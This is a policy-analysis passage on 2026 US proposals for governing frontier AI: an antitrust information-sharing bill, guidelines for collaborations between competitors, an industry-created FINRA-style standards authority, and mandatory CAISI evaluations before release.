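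Narrower measures have had a better reception. On 23 July 2026 members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. The American Institute of Physics page *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists one Republican cosponsor in the Senate, and five Republicans and four Democrats for the House version. The Forum's members already share such information, so the bill would probably serve mainly to reassure companies outside it, which the Forum hopes to bring into a trial of its sharing arrangement. In June Meserole had asked Congress to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government.

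The Justice Department and the FTC have also asked for comments on new guidelines for collaborations between competitors, to replace those they withdrew in 2024. The International Center for Law & Economics wants them to restore the old safe harbour for collaborations with up to 20% of a market and add one of 25% for research. That would do little for frontier AI, because the labs best placed to validate a test dominate the market and together would surely exceed 25%. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for a separate safe harbour for work on AI safety and security, which would fit better. A simpler proposal, published in Lawfare, is for the agencies to announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by weighing its benefits against its harms. This mostly restates the law, but written confirmation may reassure cautious lawyers. Assefi, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust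 division, said in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* that he was open to "creative solutions" as long as his staff could still crack down on unlawful collaborations.

### Proposals for a convener

The most advanced plan for a new convener is an American-led standards body for frontier AI, which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

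*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch the authority by early 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, so they now plan to go ahead without it. According to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn the labs' voluntary promises into specific standards and decide who is qualified to audit them. The working group was still discussing whether the authority should also run the model tests that CAISI now runs.

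Such a body could take on most of the steps that nobody is responsible for in the virus example, from cross-testing to the final decision. The main objection is that it would then both produce the evidence and judge it, and the companies it judged would have created it. Without a federal supervisor, it would also lack what gives brokers a strong reason to obey FINRA, and nobody has set out what it could do to a member that broke its rules. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, Stan reported.

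Others think the design could still work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the success of a FINRA-style body would depend on design choices then being made. The companies have since dropped federal oversight, probably the most important of those choices. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp disputes former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that existing law can deal with dangerous AI products, because courts act after the harm is done. If acting afterwards were enough, he argues, it would be hard to explain why so many private organisations set standards in advance for things like building materials and electrical goods. This is a good argument for having standards, but it does not settle who should control the organisation that sets them.

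The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a company could release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline, so the institute concluded that the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing. It also noted that, with only about five frontier labs, the government might assess models faster and more independently than a private assessment industry, which does not yet exist.

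The framework would have CAISI evaluate models rather than shared tests, so it would not create an equivalent of FDA qualification. But an agency that had to evaluate every new model would soon need a standard method. Labs would want a say in that method and would have a reason to bring evidence, as Merck and Novartis did.
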